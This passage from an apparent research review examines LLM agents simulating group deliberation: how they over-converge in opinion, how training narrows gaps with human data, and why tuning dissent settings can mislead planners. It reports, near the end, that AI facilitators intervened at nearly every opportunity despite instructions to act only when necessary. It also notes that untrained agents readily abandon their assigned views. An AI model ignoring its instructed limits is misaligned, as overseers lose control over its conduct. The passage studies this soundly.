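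Training brought the models closer to people in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama's public posts on new topics, which already matched people's closely before training. But new topics are what a planner would usually want to simulate. On those topics, the private opinions of the trained Qwen and Mistral agents still converged about 3.7 and 2.5 times as much as people's.

The averages are imprecise, with standard errors of around 0.15 for the public posts of people and Llama on familiar topics, so small differences in the table mean little. But in a paired comparison on those topics, training clearly reduced Llama's error in predicting how much each group would converge. The results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used conversations from the test set to choose which saved copy of each model to evaluate.

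Training also improved the agents' stances and writing. On familiar topics, Llama's average error in predicting a person's final private opinion fell from 1.81 points to 0.98, which is still about one step on the six-point scale. Its explanations of those opinions shrank from an average of 49 words longer than people's to 9 words longer. Its public posts became closer in meaning to people's, but the similarity fell when it continued real conversations instead of simulated ones. Its private explanations still shared very little wording with people's.

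One participant at first strongly disagreed that news organizations report well on government leaders, arguing that billionaires own them. The untrained Llama agent playing this person announced "a change of heart" after discussing transparency and fact-checkers, and ended in strong agreement. The trained agent kept the original view, as the real person did. But the trained agent's first-round partner also criticised the influence of money on the news, so the agent faced little pressure to change its view in that round.

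In this example, a realistic outcome doesn't guarantee that the agents disagreed realistically. Chuang and colleagues measured opinions in the public posts and private answers, but did not evaluate the chat messages separately. Trained agents could preserve a group's spread of opinion while rarely objecting to one another. Counting objections in the human and simulated chats would show whether this happened.

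### Matching how people disagree

More disagreement improves a simulation only if it resembles the disagreement among the people represented, starting with how often they disagree. Sela's mixed panels were more divided than the single-model ones, but without a human panel we can't tell whether they were divided enough or too much. Agents with very different personas can start out more divided than people, as they did in the pilot based on citizens' assemblies. Of the studies in this section, only *DEBATE* tests a remedy by comparing its results with how opinions changed in matching human groups.

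Agents also need to disagree about the same things people do. Real councillors might argue about debt and whether the county will pay, while simulated ones argue just as often about the library's design. A planner who prepared for the simulated objections would not be ready for questions about money. None of these studies checked whether its remedy made agents raise the objections that people raised. The similarity scores in *DEBATE* are only a partial substitute, since two posts about the county's grant can score as similar while taking opposite sides.

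Finally, the agents who change their minds in a simulation have to correspond to the people who changed theirs in the real meeting. Suppose 100 people are evenly split before a meeting and nobody switches, but in the simulation 20 agents switch in each direction. The final result is correct, but the simulation is wrong about 40 people. In the Shin-Kori poll, few people switched sides, while most of those who arrived undecided chose one. A simulation could match the final vote without reproducing this pattern.

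Chuang and colleagues counted how many participants moved from each point on the opinion scale to every other, then calculated how far each model's counts were from the human ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For Llama's private opinions on familiar topics, training reduced the distance from 0.88 to 0.36. Trained agents were more likely to stay at the ends of the scale, as people did, instead of drifting towards the middle. This is the best evidence here that a remedy can make changes of opinion more human as well as less frequent.

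Untrained small models may struggle to reproduce gradual changes of position. Before settling on the coherence check, Sela tried letting evaluators reconsider their votes. Evaluators who saw everyone's critiques often switched to whichever policy no one had criticized. When Sela instead asked them to reread only their own reasoning, none changed a vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position completely or give it up. People can also concede a point without changing their vote, such as by admitting that the town needs a library while still voting against the proposed one.

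### Tuning dissent to a target

If a simulation produces too little dissent, a designer may be tempted to adjust it until the amount looks right. Suppose a simulated council of five approves every proposal unanimously unless at least one member has instructions to hold out against it. If each member independently receives those instructions with probability *p*, the chance of a divided council is

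1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

With *p* at 30%, the chance Tsirmpas and colleagues used for trolls, 83% of councils would be divided. A designer who believes that half of real councils would be divided can set *p* to 13% and get almost exactly half. That result is not evidence for the designer's belief, because the designer chose *p* to produce it.

The setting is also the same for every proposal. Suppose real councils divide over 20% of playground repairs and 80% of new libraries, and the two kinds of proposal are equally common. The tuned simulation matches the overall average of 50%, but it predicts 50% for both kinds, so it is wrong by 30 percentage points on each. It can't predict which proposals will divide a council, though a planner probably wanted a simulation for that purpose.

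Less obvious settings can have the same effect. In the troll study, whoever spoke just before the current speaker had a 40% chance of getting the next turn. Raising that chance produces more arguments between two or three participants, and lowering it produces less interaction. Tsirmpas and colleagues tried different values and chose 40% because it seemed to give a good balance. They recommend keeping such choices as unbiased as possible, and acknowledge that both their trolls and their turn-taking rule depart from this.

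Tuning is reasonable if the designer uses some human discussions to choose the settings and different ones to test them. The test should include new topics and check whether the simulation predicts which groups will stay divided as well as how many. *DEBATE*'s new topics provide part of this test. Where no human data exist, a planner can try a range of settings and report how the result changes. If a plan for the library fails even when only a few councillors hold out, the exact number of holdouts may not matter.

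Invented dissent can also help designers find a system's weaknesses, even if they don't know how often real people would disagree. Tsirmpas and colleagues wanted to find out how AI facilitators handle hostile discussions, so they simulated some. The facilitators intervened at nearly every opportunity, despite instructions to do so only when necessary.
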